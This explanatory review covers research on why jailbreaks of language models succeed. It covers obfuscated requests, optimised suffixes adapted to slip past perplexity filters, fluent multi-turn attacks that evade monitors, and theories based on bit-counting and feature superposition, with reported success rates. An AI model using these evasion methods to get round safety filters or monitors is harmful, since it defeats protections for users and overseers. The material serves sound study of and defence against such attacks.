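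For one category of harmful request, GPT-4 rated each request's maliciousness from 0 to 10, and its own uncertainty about that rating. Unaltered requests averaged 10 for maliciousness and 1.0 for uncertainty. One kind of altered request averaged 6.3 for maliciousness and 6.8 for uncertainty, and another averaged 6.8 and 6.2. The model could usually still work out the altered words, as mismatched generalisation requires.

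The altered requests also got harmful answers more often. None of the unaltered text requests succeeded against GPT-4 in any of the seven categories, while the altered ones succeeded 0% to 42% of the time, depending on the category. On a separate set of requests with images, altering the requests raised the success rate from 16% to 74% for GPT-4o and from 6% to 52% for o1, a 2024 model that reasons before answering. The researchers scored the most harmful of several replies to altered versions of each request, so some of the increase may come from extra attempts.

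Jeong and colleagues' results do not establish that uncertainty made the attacks succeed. Some milder changes to images raised the reported uncertainty from 1.2 to 5.4, but requests with those changes succeeded only slightly more often than unaltered ones. The researchers suggest that safety training had covered the milder changes. They had no access to the training data, so they inferred what it covered from which attacks failed.

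Steindl, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Obfuscation Attacks and Large Language Model Uncertainty*, also doubt that a model's own statements about its confidence are reliable here, because whatever leads it to give a harmful answer could also distort those statements. They instead measured the entropy of the model's replies, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more replies. They estimated it from 25 replies per prompt for two sizes of Llama 2, using three harmful requests, each in plain wording and in a convoluted rewording that the models tended to answer. Rewording raised the entropy by a factor of 2.1 to 3.6. When a model first simplified the reworded prompts, the entropy fell most of the way back to its level for the plain wording.

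But the model refused the plain requests and answered the reworded ones. Refusals are usually short and formulaic, while a detailed answer can be worded in many ways, so the entropy would probably have risen even if the model had been completely confident that it should answer. Harmless questions in the same convoluted style, or reworded requests that the model still refused, would make a better comparison. With only three requests, the study can't separate these possibilities.

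### Theories of limited coverage

Two theoretical papers try to show that gaps of this kind are unavoidable. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Intrinsic Ethical Vulnerability of Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that safety training creates only local "safety regions". They write the probability of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ after safety training as

$$P_{\text{aligned}}(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,P_{\text{pretrained}}(y \mid x)\,e^{A(x,y)-\gamma D(x,y)} & \text{if } x \text{ is in the aligned region} \\ P_{\text{pretrained}}(y \mid x)\,e^{-\gamma D(x,y)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

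The term $A$ lowers the probability of harmful replies, $D$ keeps the model close to its pretrained version, $\gamma$ sets the strength of $D$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Outside the aligned region, $A$ disappears, and the model behaves much as it did before safety training.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on that disappearance, and so on the assumption that refusals do not generalise beyond the region. In a real network the same parameters process every prompt, so training on one request also changes the replies to others. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused nearly all the harmful instructions in the test by Qi and colleagues, though its developers had presumably not trained it on each of them. If the region contains only the training prompts, the theory is wrong about such cases. If it also contains whatever the model has learned to refuse, the theory needs an independent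 way to tell where the region ends.

Lian and colleagues also derive a minimum risk for prompts outside the region. They take the pretrained model's risk, subtract a term for how far and how strongly the training pulls on the parameters, and halve the result. If the term is at least as large as the pretrained model's risk, the minimum is zero and guarantees no danger. They report that an attack based on their ideas succeeded every time on 19 of 23 models, including an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1. This is strong evidence that the models were vulnerable, but because the attack searched for prompts that worked, it could also have succeeded if refusals generalised well but not perfectly.

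Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, take a different route that does not need a sharp boundary. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as making a cake, and a query, which is the wording around it. The concept determines which answers are possible, and the query changes only how probable each one is. For a harmful concept $c$ and a query $q$, a jailbreak succeeds if the total probability of harmful answers reaches some threshold $p$:

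$$\sum_{e \in E_h(c)} P(e \mid q,c) \ge p$$

Here $E_h(c)$ is the set of harmful answers. If the threshold is 10% and one wording gives harmful answers a total probability of 1%, an attacker needs another wording that raises that probability tenfold. Su and colleagues prove a lower bound on the chance of a successful jailbreak and conclude that no alignment of this kind can rule out jailbreaks.

They assume that safety training leaves harmful answers possible, and that the model gives meaningful answers to any plausible prompt, even one absent from its training data. The first assumption is easy to accept in a weak sense, because softmax never gives any token a probability of zero. But an answer with a probability of $10^{-30}$ is no practical danger, so the risk depends largely on how far an attacker's wording can raise the probability of a harmful answer. The second assumption implies that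 the model's understanding generalises widely, which is already half of mismatched generalisation.

Another of their results bounds a pretrained model's average error on harmful prompts, but the bound gets weaker as those prompts get rarer. If harmful prompts make up a share $\alpha$ of all prompts, the bound for them is $1/\alpha$ times the bound for all prompts. With an overall bound of 0.01 and a 10% share, the bound for harmful prompts is 0.1. With a 0.1% share it is 10, which is useless because this kind of error can never exceed 1. The model might still do well on the rare prompts, as Reizinger and colleagues found, but its average performance does not guarantee it.

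### Prediction or label?

Someone who sees a jailbreak succeed can almost always say that safety training had not covered it. To predict whether a jailbreak will succeed, they would need to know what the training covered and how far its effects extend beyond that.

Jain and colleagues knew what the safety data contained, at least with respect to the held-out tokens, and the predicted failures occurred. Lin and colleagues came close to this by changing Vicuna's training, after which the failure mostly disappeared. With the commercial models, researchers had to guess what the safety data contained, and their guesses are poor predictors of which attacks succeed more often. For example, Wei and colleagues replaced letters with similar-looking numbers and symbols. GPT-4 answered 9% of these requests and refused 84%, while Claude refused all of them. The models could evidently read this spelling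 and still refuse. Perhaps the safety data included it, or perhaps refusals generalised to it from ordinary spelling. Unless someone can check the data, mismatched generalisation is compatible with the models either refusing or answering.

The account is better at predicting which models will be vulnerable to a given format. A model that cannot read the format should be safe from attacks that use it, as GPT-3.5 Turbo was from base-64, and a successor that learns to read it may lose that protection. Researchers can test whether a model reads a format by giving it harmless requests in that format, which requires no access to safety data. A fuller test of the account would use an open model with public training data. Researchers could list formats that are common in pretraining and absent from safety training, check that the model follows harmless instructions in each, and then try harmful ones.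 If the model refused most of the harmful instructions, narrow coverage would explain much less than its supporters think.

The account only partly explains why optimised suffixes work. Safety data presumably contains few harmful requests followed by gibberish, and the request remains easy to read, but both points also hold for random gibberish, so they don't explain what optimising the suffix adds.

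## Do attacks stop working when they must look like ordinary text?

The most direct way to test whether improbable text causes jailbreaks is to forbid such text in attacks. If jailbreaks work because the inputs are unfamiliar to the model, successful attacks should then become rarer or harder to produce.

One way to test this is with a perplexity filter, which measures how improbable a prompt is and blocks it above a set limit. Alon and Kamfonas proposed one in 2023 and, according to *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), found that nearly 90% of the suffixes from Zou and colleagues' search had a perplexity above 1,000. Other researchers then tried to optimise prompts that would pass such a filter, with little success even against Vicuna. Boreiko and colleagues argue that this lack of success created a false sense of security.

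### Ten models behind a filter

Boreiko and colleagues computed the word-pair perplexity described earlier from counts over a trillion tokens, and set a limit that 99.9% of natural text passes. They ran five attacks on ten open models from 2023 and 2024, using 300 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Every model had a standing instruction to behave safely. A fine-tuned Llama 2 classified the replies, and its labels matched human labels on 92% of a sample of 2,000.

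GCG and PRS search over tokens without regard to readability. GCG is the suffix search of Zou and colleagues, and PRS is a random search that also places the request inside a fixed template. The other three attacks, AutoDAN, BEAST and PAIR, use language models to produce more fluent text. The table gives average success rates over the ten models.

| Attack | No filter | Filter applied to the same prompts | Attack adapted to the filter |
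|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

PRS and GCG can mostly succeed without improbable text. The first two columns of figures show that the filter removed nearly all their successes, but the original searches used rare pairs freely because nothing restricted them. Once Boreiko and colleagues adapted the attacks to the filter, PRS and GCG recovered most of what they had lost.

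Avoiding rare pairs reduced attack success more on some models than on others. For PRS, the success rate fell by 19 percentage points on Llama 2-7B (from 82% to 63%), 15 on Llama 3 8B and 14 on Llama 3.2 1B, but by at most five points on the other seven models. An explanation based on improbable text would have to account for this difference.

However, PRS combines optimised tokens with a template that is written in readable language and stays the same throughout the search. The template may account for much of the 82%. GCG has no template, so its results are easier to interpret. It was much weaker than PRS without the filter. It also kept most of its success under the filter, though it lost about a third on the two Llama 2 models.

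### What the filter lets through

The adapted suffixes were still very odd. For PRS on Llama 2-7B, the median word-pair perplexity fell from about 12 million to 36,045, which is just under the limit of 38,276 but far higher than that of ordinary prose.

The perplexity limit is loose because it has to let through nearly everything people write, including code, forum posts and unusual names. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a program that gave every token an equal chance would assign each one a probability of 1/32,000. Text in which every token was that improbable would have a perplexity of 32,000 and would still pass.

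A little arithmetic shows how much difference a tighter limit could make. Any string of $n$ tokens with a perplexity of $L$ or less, counted from a fixed starting token, has a probability of at least $L^{-n}$. The probabilities of all strings of that length cannot add up to more than one, so

$$\text{number of strings with perplexity} \le L \;\;\le\;\; L^{\,n}$$

There are about $10^{90}$ possible strings of twenty Llama 2 tokens. A limit of 100 would leave at most $10^{40}$ of them. That would remove almost all the strings but could still leave far more than any search could try. At a limit of 38,276, the formula doesn't guarantee any reduction. In practice, the filter does block many strings, including the original PRS suffixes, but it still allows a lot of gibberish.

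A filter that counts word pairs also misses oddities that extend over longer stretches, because every pair of neighbours in a string can be fairly common even though the whole makes no sense. Boreiko and colleagues tried counting sequences of up to six tokens, but the filter became worse at separating natural text from suffixes. Natural text also contains many long sequences missing from the counts, as Merrill and colleagues found with the Pile.

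A language model can take all the preceding text into account, so its perplexity should be a better measure of this kind of oddity. By Llama 2-7B's own perplexity, the adapted PRS suffixes had a median of 56,338, down from 784,487. A filter based on that measure, with a limit of 5,000, would therefore probably have blocked most of them. Boreiko and colleagues tested this kind of filter too, with a version of PRS adapted to it, on the first 50 requests:

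| Filter on Llama 2-7B | Success rate | Median computation, relative to no filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1 |
| Word-pair perplexity | 62% | 1.5 |
| Llama 2-7B's own perplexity | 62% | 6.8 |

The success rate was the same under both filters, even though the researchers gave the attack on the second filter fewer search steps. That attack used more computation, but this does not necessarily mean that suitable prompts were harder to find. The attacker has to run a language model to check each candidate against the second filter, whereas word-pair perplexity needs only a table of counts. A limit of 5,000 is still loose, so this result does not show that PRS would succeed with normal prose.

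### A stricter limit

Boreiko and colleagues then tightened the word-pair limit and again ran PRS against Llama 2-7B on the first 50 requests. PRS had succeeded on 90% of these requests with no filter and 62% with the looser limit. When the limit let through only 95% of natural text, the attack's success rate stayed at or below about 25%. This drop is the best evidence in the study that improbable text helps an attack.

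This drop may mean that prompts that work on Llama 2-7B are much rarer among less improbable strings, as expected from the argument about unfamiliar inputs. Or such prompts may be common enough but hard for this particular search to find, since a strict filter rejects many of the small changes by which the search improves a prompt. Boreiko and colleagues leave open the possibility that a better attack would succeed more often under the stricter limit. The drop might also be smaller on other models, since even the loose filter reduced PRS's success most on Llama 2-7B.

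They also tried the prompts from PRS and GCG on larger models, including GPT-4o. As the limit tightened, the prompts worked less often on Llama 2-7B but still worked often on most of the larger models. Perhaps the more probable prompts depended less on the particular parameters of one model. For PRS, the fixed template could also explain some of the transfer.

A limit that blocks one piece of natural text in twenty would annoy many users, especially those writing in languages other than English. Even with the loose limit, the filter rejected 0.3% of the benchmark's requests in English, but 29% in German translation and 68.7% in Finnish. A Finnish sentence is improbable by these counts, which come mostly from English text, even if it is ordinary for a model that has learned Finnish.

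### More natural pairs on Llama 3.1

Boreiko and colleagues found that the word pairs in successful prompts differed between models. On Llama 2-7B, the original PRS suffixes relied heavily on pairs that never occurred in the trillion tokens, while the adapted suffixes rarely used such pairs. On Llama 3.1 8B, even the original suffixes used more common pairs. The filter still blocked all of these suffixes as too unusual, but adapting the attack reduced its success only from 97% to 96%.

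The researchers tentatively suggest that Llama 3.1's developers had trained it on adversarial prompts, and that this made it more resistant to gibberish and pushed the search towards more natural text. If so, the training changed which prompts worked without making PRS much less successful. We would expect a larger drop in success if gibberish were the main source of the weakness.

The difference could also come partly from the tokenisers. Llama 3.1's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, but the filter counts pairs of Llama 2 tokens. A long word that is a single token in Llama 3.1 may be split into several Llama 2 tokens, and the pairs inside a familiar word are common. A random string of Llama 3.1 tokens might therefore score as more natural under the filter than a random string of Llama 2 tokens. Comparing the suffixes with random strings from each vocabulary would show how much of the difference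 comes from the tokenisers.

### Attacks in fluent text

In the tests by Boreiko and colleagues, the three attacks designed to be fluent were weaker on average than the adapted searches. But AutoDAN beat adapted GCG on some models, such as Gemma 2 2B, where it succeeded 50% of the time compared with 30% for adapted GCG. The lower averages could mean either that fluent text is a poor way to attack a model or that these three methods were poor at finding the fluent prompts that work.

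Later results favour the second explanation. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) reports attacks using prompts with perplexity similar to ordinary user prompts. With 100 attempts per request, these attacks obtained harmful answers to 53% of requests from GPT-5 at its minimum reasoning setting. GCG suffixes made on a Llama model succeeded on 4%.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, found a similar contrast in models with extra training against attacks, which had become fairly resistant to gibberish suffixes but remained very vulnerable to ordinary language. They tested four hardened versions of Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful requests. GCG's gibberish suffixes succeeded on 3% to 9% of the requests, while prompts in natural text succeeded on 77% to 94%. On the ordinary version of the model, the figures were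 39% and 98%. The natural-text attack generates many different prompts for each request, so some of its advantage may come from the number of attempts.

Hu and colleagues explain this by distinguishing data-specific prompts from model-specific ones. Harmful text would naturally follow a data-specific prompt, so the prompt should work on many models trained on similar data. A model-specific prompt exploits the quirks of one model and generally shouldn't transfer. Hu and colleagues classify GCG suffixes as model-specific, which fits their own results but is harder to reconcile with the transfer that Zou and colleagues and Ball and colleagues observed. Many suffixes are probably partly data-specific and partly model-specific.

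Pratap and colleagues tested readable jailbreaks on six newer open models. They collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources and scored them with a perplexity filter at five thresholds. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 resulting records, including 346 in which the attack had succeeded. This result carries less weight because the records repeat the same 100 prompts, and because the researchers had defined the jailbreaks they were studying as fluent text of ordinary perplexity.

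With no filter, Granite 4.1 gave harmful answers to 56 of the 100 fluent prompts and Phi-4 to 24, so fluent text alone was enough to get harmful answers from two of the models. Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6, OLMo 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 refused all 100, but they may have seen these prompts or similar ones in training, since the prompts were already public. These four models did less well when a harmful goal was spread over several fluent messages. Even with a monitor meant to stop these attacks, attack success rates ranged from 5% for OLMo 3.1 to 75.7% for DeepSeek-R1.

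One defence in the same study makes readable jailbreaks stranger by randomly changing some of their characters. It gets replies to ten altered copies of each prompt and takes a majority vote. The average attack success rate barely changed, from 13.3% to 15.2%. Against Phi-4 it rose from 24% to 38%, and the researchers suggest that the noise disturbed wording on which the model's refusals depended. Against Granite it fell from 56% to 49%. The study tested 30 combinations of model and defence, so a few differences as large as Phi-4's could easily arise by chance, and the vote makes the effect of the noise hard to isolate. These results give little sign that random strangeness generally makes a jailbreak more effective.

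Perplexity filters evidently cannot stop fluent attacks. Attackers can also evade checks for unusual activations, so a prompt that passes such a check may still be unsafe. However, *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly every jailbreak technique tested set off at least one filter that looks for harmful content.

### Necessary, helpful or incidental?

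Jailbreaks do not need improbable text, because readable prompts worked on Granite 4.1 and Phi-4. Many readable jailbreaks seem to work by making a model's aims conflict. It is less clear whether a short optimised suffix that reads like normal prose could work on a well-trained model without a template or story around it. The adapted suffixes avoided the rarest pairs, but none of these experiments required them to make sense.

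Improbable text probably helps token searches on some models. Llama 2-7B is the clearest case, since success fell each time the limit tightened. On models such as Starling, where PRS succeeded 96% of the time with or without the filter, the rare pairs don't seem to contribute to the attack's success.

More improbable text does not seem to be more dangerous, either. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) compared prompts' perplexity with a judge's scores for the replies. Prompt perplexity was a poor predictor of whether an attack would fail, although values above 100 predicted failure to some extent. Some prompts above that level still succeeded if the model's reply was fluent. This fits the earlier point that a model has to understand a request before it can give a harmful answer.

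These results count against the claim that jailbreaks work mainly because their text is improbable. They do little to weaken the mismatched generalisation explanation, because a perplexity filter built from general text does not measure how far a prompt is from the safety data.

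## Does the geometry of the mapping explain the vulnerability?

Attacks can keep much of their success without the rarest text, so the vulnerability may come from how models map inputs to outputs rather than from unusual inputs. On one account, an attacker controls far more of the input than is needed to determine the output. On another, the vulnerability comes from models packing many features into too few dimensions. Both accounts grew out of research on image classifiers, which had the same problem years before chatbots did.

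### Earlier explanations from images

An adversarial image has been changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) describes several early explanations. In 2015, Goodfellow and colleagues blamed linearity, because many tiny changes can add up. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number by a weight of 0.05 or −0.05 and adds the results to get a score. If an attacker changes every number by 0.001 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by about 7.5. Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.02.

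In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued that classifiers also rely on "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the label but are easy to disturb. They trained a classifier on adversarial images labelled with the wrong classes the attacks had targeted, and it still learned to classify normal images correctly. The tiny changes made by the attacks evidently carried real information about the classes.

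Neither explanation transfers directly to text, because tokens are discrete, although the vectors that a model looks up for them can change by any amount.

### Counting what an attacker controls

In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (2025), Fort uses these vectors to test the hypothesis that a main cause of the vulnerability is the mismatch between the sizes of the input and output. Earlier researchers had suggested similar explanations, and a first version of Fort's work appeared in 2023 as *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*. An image attacker, for example, can adjust 150,528 numbers to change a choice among perhaps a thousand labels. Researchers can't easily vary the number of labels over a wide range, but they can ask a language model for an output of any length.

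In the main experiments, the attacker adds arbitrary numbers to the vectors of the first $a$ tokens and tries to make the model produce a chosen sequence of $t$ tokens. We can measure both the attacker's input and the target sequence in bits, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice. Picking one token from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens takes $\log_2 V$ bits, so specifying the target sequence takes $t\log_2 V$ bits. If each vector has $d$ numbers and each number takes up $p$ bits, the attacker controls $adp$ bits.

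Now suppose the attacker needs $\chi$ bits of input to fix each bit of output. The longest sequence the attacker can control, $t_{\max}$, then satisfies

$$\chi\, t_{\max} \log_2 V = a\,d\,p$$

and dividing by $\chi\log_2 V$ gives

$$t_{\max} = \kappa a, \qquad \kappa = \frac{dp}{\chi \log_2 V}$$

The controllable length should therefore grow in proportion to the number of attacked tokens. Fort calls $\kappa$ the attack multiplier and $\chi$ the attack resistance. An experiment can measure $\kappa$, and the resistance follows from it:

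$$\chi = \frac{dp}{\kappa \log_2 V}$$

Pythia-1.4B has vectors of 2,048 numbers with 16 bits each and a vocabulary of $V = 50{,}304$ tokens, so $\log_2 V$ is about 15.6. Its measured multiplier is 128.4, so changing one token's vector controls about 128 tokens of output. The resistance is $2048 \times 16 / (128.4 \times 15.6)$, or about 16 bits of input per bit of output.

For an attacker to be able to reach every possible target, the resistance must be at least 1, because $b$ bits of input allow only $2^b$ different inputs, and under greedy decoding each input leads to a single output. But having enough bits does not guarantee control. A model that refused every input would receive just as many bits, and no attacker could steer it. The counting argument therefore gives only an upper limit on control, and experiments are needed to measure how much control a trained model allows.

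### Testing the law

Fort chose the surrounding text and the target tokens at random and searched for each attack with 300 gradient steps. The score was the share of target tokens that the model ranked first, and $t_{\max}$ was the target length at which this share fell to half. On Pythia-1.4B, $t_{\max}$ was 124 when the attack changed one token's vector, 262 with two, 511 with four and 910 with eight. Fort also used a single change to attack several texts at once, each with its own target. $t_{\max}$ then fell to 71 with two texts, 34 with four and 17 with eight. These values are close to what the law predicts.

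At $t_{\max}$, however, about half of the target tokens are still wrong, so "control" is a loose term here. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) used a much stricter standard. They placed one adjustable vector in front of a text and searched for values that would make the model reproduce the text with more than 99% accuracy. For Pythia-1.4B, a single vector could reproduce 139 tokens of randomly chosen words. This slightly exceeds Fort's figure, presumably because their search was more thorough, so the looser standard doesn't seem to have exaggerated the attacker's power.

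The results also support near-proportional growth in the number of tokens reproduced as vectors are added. One vector made Llama-3.2-1B reproduce 512 tokens from a book, and sixteen vectors made it reproduce 7,168, which is 14 times as many.

Most attackers can choose only tokens, which give them far less to work with. For Pythia-70M, one vector contains $512 \times 16 = 8{,}192$ bits, while a choice of token is worth 15.6. If the resistance is the same for both, the number of output tokens that one input token controls should be

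$$\kappa_{\text{token}} = \frac{\log_2 V}{\chi \log_2 V} = \frac{1}{\chi}$$

This model had a resistance of 21.7 in the attacks on vectors, so each input token should fix about 0.046 output tokens. Fort tested this prediction by replacing the first tokens of a text one position at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. Fixing one output token took about 12 input tokens, fixing two took 17 and fixing four took 33. These rates, 0.085 to 0.120 output tokens per input token, are about two to two and a half times the prediction. This is fairly close for a simple theory applied to two attacks that differ more than 500-fold in bits per token.

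Tokens gave the attacker more control over the output per bit than arbitrary vectors did, with a resistance of about 8 instead of 22. Fort attributes this to training, which prepared the model for tokens but not for vectors that correspond to nothing in its training data. If he is right, unfamiliar inputs reduced the attacker's control per bit, whereas we would expect them to increase it if unfamiliarity were itself the weakness. But the model may also ignore much of the precision in each of a vector's numbers. If only about 6 of the 16 bits in each number affected the output, the resistance to vector attacks would also be about 8.

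### Where the counting fits badly

The theory predicts that the multiplier grows in proportion to the length of the vectors if the resistance stays the same. Fort's results for eight models are mixed.

| Model | Numbers per vector | Attack multiplier | Attack resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
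| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

Fort stresses that the resistance is stable, at about 16 to 25. That range applies to the Pythia models, whose parameter counts differ 40-fold, but the full range is 15 to 49. If Pythia-2.8B had the same resistance as Pythia-1.4B, its multiplier would be about 161, but its measured multiplier is lower than Pythia-1.4B's. The low value is probably not a measurement error, because Kuratov and colleagues also found that Pythia-2.8B could store less text in a vector than smaller models. They suggest that the larger Pythia models may be undertrained.

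Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same number of parameters and equally long vectors, yet one has almost twice the resistance of the other. Dimension can't explain this difference, which most likely comes from training. In tests by Kuratov and colleagues, one vector fixed 316 tokens of random words in Llama-3.2-1B and 792 in Llama-3.1-8B. By Fort's formula, these newer models have resistances of about 6 and 5, compared with about 15 for Pythia-1.4B in the same tests. Better pretraining may make a model easier to steer through its vectors. The law's proportionality holds up well within a model, but its constant depends on factors the theory leaves out.

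### From random text to a refusal

These experiments tested control of a model's output in general. Fort's targets were random tokens, and the models had no safety training, so they had no refusals to overcome. Safety training might considerably change how well a model resists attack, and Fort expects that training against adversarial inputs probably would.

In one respect a jailbreak should be much easier than Fort's task, because the attacker doesn't need an unlikely string of tokens. Kuratov and colleagues found that how much text a vector could store depended on how improbable the text was to the model, not on its length. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce 1,568 tokens of a book from one vector but only 792 tokens of random words. It did equally well on fan fiction that was newer than the model, so it had not simply memorised the books. Forcing a text $y$ after a request $x$ therefore takes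 closer to $-\log_2 p(y\mid x)$ bits than to $\log_2 V$ bits for every token.

Suppose a chatbot gives an agreeing opening a probability of one in a million. Making that opening nearly certain takes about 20 bits. At the resistance of 8.3 that Fort measured for tokens on Pythia-70M, the attacker needs about 166 bits of input, or 11 freely chosen tokens. A modern chatbot's resistance could be quite different, but the example shows that a short suffix may carry enough bits. The same measurement may explain why Cherepanova and Zou could seldom elicit random strings. At 0.12 output tokens per input token, a 20-token prompt controls only two or three random tokens, though it may elicit a whole sentence to which the model already assigns a fairly high probability.

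The attacker doesn't need strange text for any of this. Ordinary text with a perplexity of about 20 carries $\log_2 20$, or 4.3 bits, per token, so the 166 bits take a sentence or two, about 38 tokens instead of 11. This assumes that a bit of ordinary text has as much influence as a bit of gibberish.

On this account, a perplexity filter should make attacks longer without stopping them. Boreiko and colleagues' looser perplexity limit was higher than the number of tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, so by this count it barely restricted the attacker. That fits the small drop in their strongest search's success rate on most models, but not the larger drop on Llama 2-7B. Under their stricter limit, the search succeeded much less often. If the number of bits is what matters, longer suffixes should restore much of that success, which would be simple to test.

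An attacker can control many more bits in an image than in a suffix. Some models that accept images turn each image into vectors and place them among the text vectors. Fort points out that attackers can therefore influence these vectors without access to the model's internals.

Counting bits implies that each model has many successful prompts, but it does not explain why a prompt optimised on one model works on another. To explain that, we need to know something about what the mapping computes.

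### More features than dimensions

Researchers often describe a model's activations as a sum of features. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French, and the model represents it as a direction in activation space. A layer with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. But *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) explains that the number of directions that are almost at right angles can grow exponentially with $d$. A network can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, which the paper calls superposition.

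Language models seem to need this. Llama 3 8B, for example, has to compute a score for each of the more than 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary from a last layer with only 4,096 dimensions.

The cost is that features interfere with each other. Let $a_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, a vector of length 1. The activations are $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, and a later layer reads feature $j$ by measuring how far $h$ extends along $v_j$:

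$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

A feature's reading is its own strength plus a contribution from every other active feature that overlaps with it. On ordinary inputs this contribution is small because most features are absent. If three other features are active at strength 1 and each has an overlap of 0.05, an absent feature gets a reading of 0.15. The network can learn to ignore readings below, say, 0.5. But if an attacker activates 40 features at strength 1, chosen because each overlaps by 0.05 in the same direction, the reading is 2.0 and the network treats the absent feature as strongly present.

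Which features the attacker picks matters more than how many. Forty features picked at random would have a mix of positive and negative overlaps, so they would typically shift the reading by only about 0.3 in either direction, and the network would still ignore them. This could explain why random gibberish does so much less than optimised gibberish. The attacker could also pick 40 features with an overlap of −0.05 and cancel the reading of a feature that is present at strength 2. If that feature marked a request as harmful, the model might no longer refuse, though this doesn't show that successful suffixes work this way.

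### Evidence from toy models

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. With five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that as superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial changes of at most a tenth of the average size of the input. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is "very unclear" what their results imply for real networks.

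In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks on data that varied in how often the features were present, which changed how much superposition the networks used. The correlation between the number of features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. Training the networks on adversarial inputs also reduced the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the average interference between features was twice as high in an ordinary network as in one trained this way.

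Changing how often features occur also changes the data, so the correlation alone can't prove that superposition causes the vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change in the data should have made the effect look smaller. They also found that the hardened networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest. The way features overlap seems to matter as well as their number.

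Stevinson and colleagues looked more closely at the arrangement of the features. Their network receives evidence for several classes and has to name the class with the most evidence, but a middle layer has fewer dimensions than there are classes. If $E$ is the matrix that maps inputs to this layer, and $w_s$ and $w_t$ are the directions from which the network reads the original class and the attacker's target class, the most effective small change to the input is

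$$\delta \propto E^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

Because the directions overlap, changing the evidence for one class usually changes the evidence for others too. The changes found by a standard gradient attack pointed almost exactly the same way as those given by the formula, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score 0. This match is less surprising because in a linear network the formula is also the gradient that the attack follows. Shi and colleagues point out that the formula does not show that superposition is the source of the vulnerability.

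When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network gave each class its own perpendicular direction, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct answer, so a network that solves the task exactly has no adversarial inputs by definition. The experiment shows that having fewer dimensions than classes was enough to create adversarial inputs. When the researchers forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class.

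Another experiment tested whether the arrangement of features explains why attacks transfer between networks. Networks that differ only in their random starting values can arrange unrelated features in many ways. If certain features often occur together, training favours arrangements in which those features interfere little, which leaves fewer possibilities. Attacks transferred 5% of the time when the features were unrelated, 33% when they came in pairs and 98% when all of them followed a common pattern. Models trained on similar data could therefore share weaknesses because the data led them to similar arrangements.

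Chang and colleagues found that two separately trained language models agreed only slightly more on which jailbreaks worked when they shared pretraining data than when they did not. This gives little support to the idea that the geometry of the mapping explains why optimised suffixes transfer between chatbots. However, the different collections of text may have had much the same patterns of co-occurrence, and most of the jailbreaks were readable prompts rather than optimised suffixes.

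### Evidence from image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues next trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict which other classes an attack would affect. For example, an attack that made a classifier mistake a truck for a car also lowered its score for "horse" and raised its score for "ship". On a dataset with ten classes, the correlation between the predicted and observed effects fell from 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions to 0.16 when it had ten. On a dataset with a hundred classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

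Interference in this layer explains the form of the attacks very well when the layer is extremely narrow, but rather poorly when it is wider. Widening the layer also didn't make the classifiers safe, since Shi and colleagues note that robustness to attacks stayed low and roughly flat across widths. Interference between the final class directions therefore can't be the main reason these classifiers are vulnerable, though features may still interfere in earlier layers, which the experiment did not measure. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

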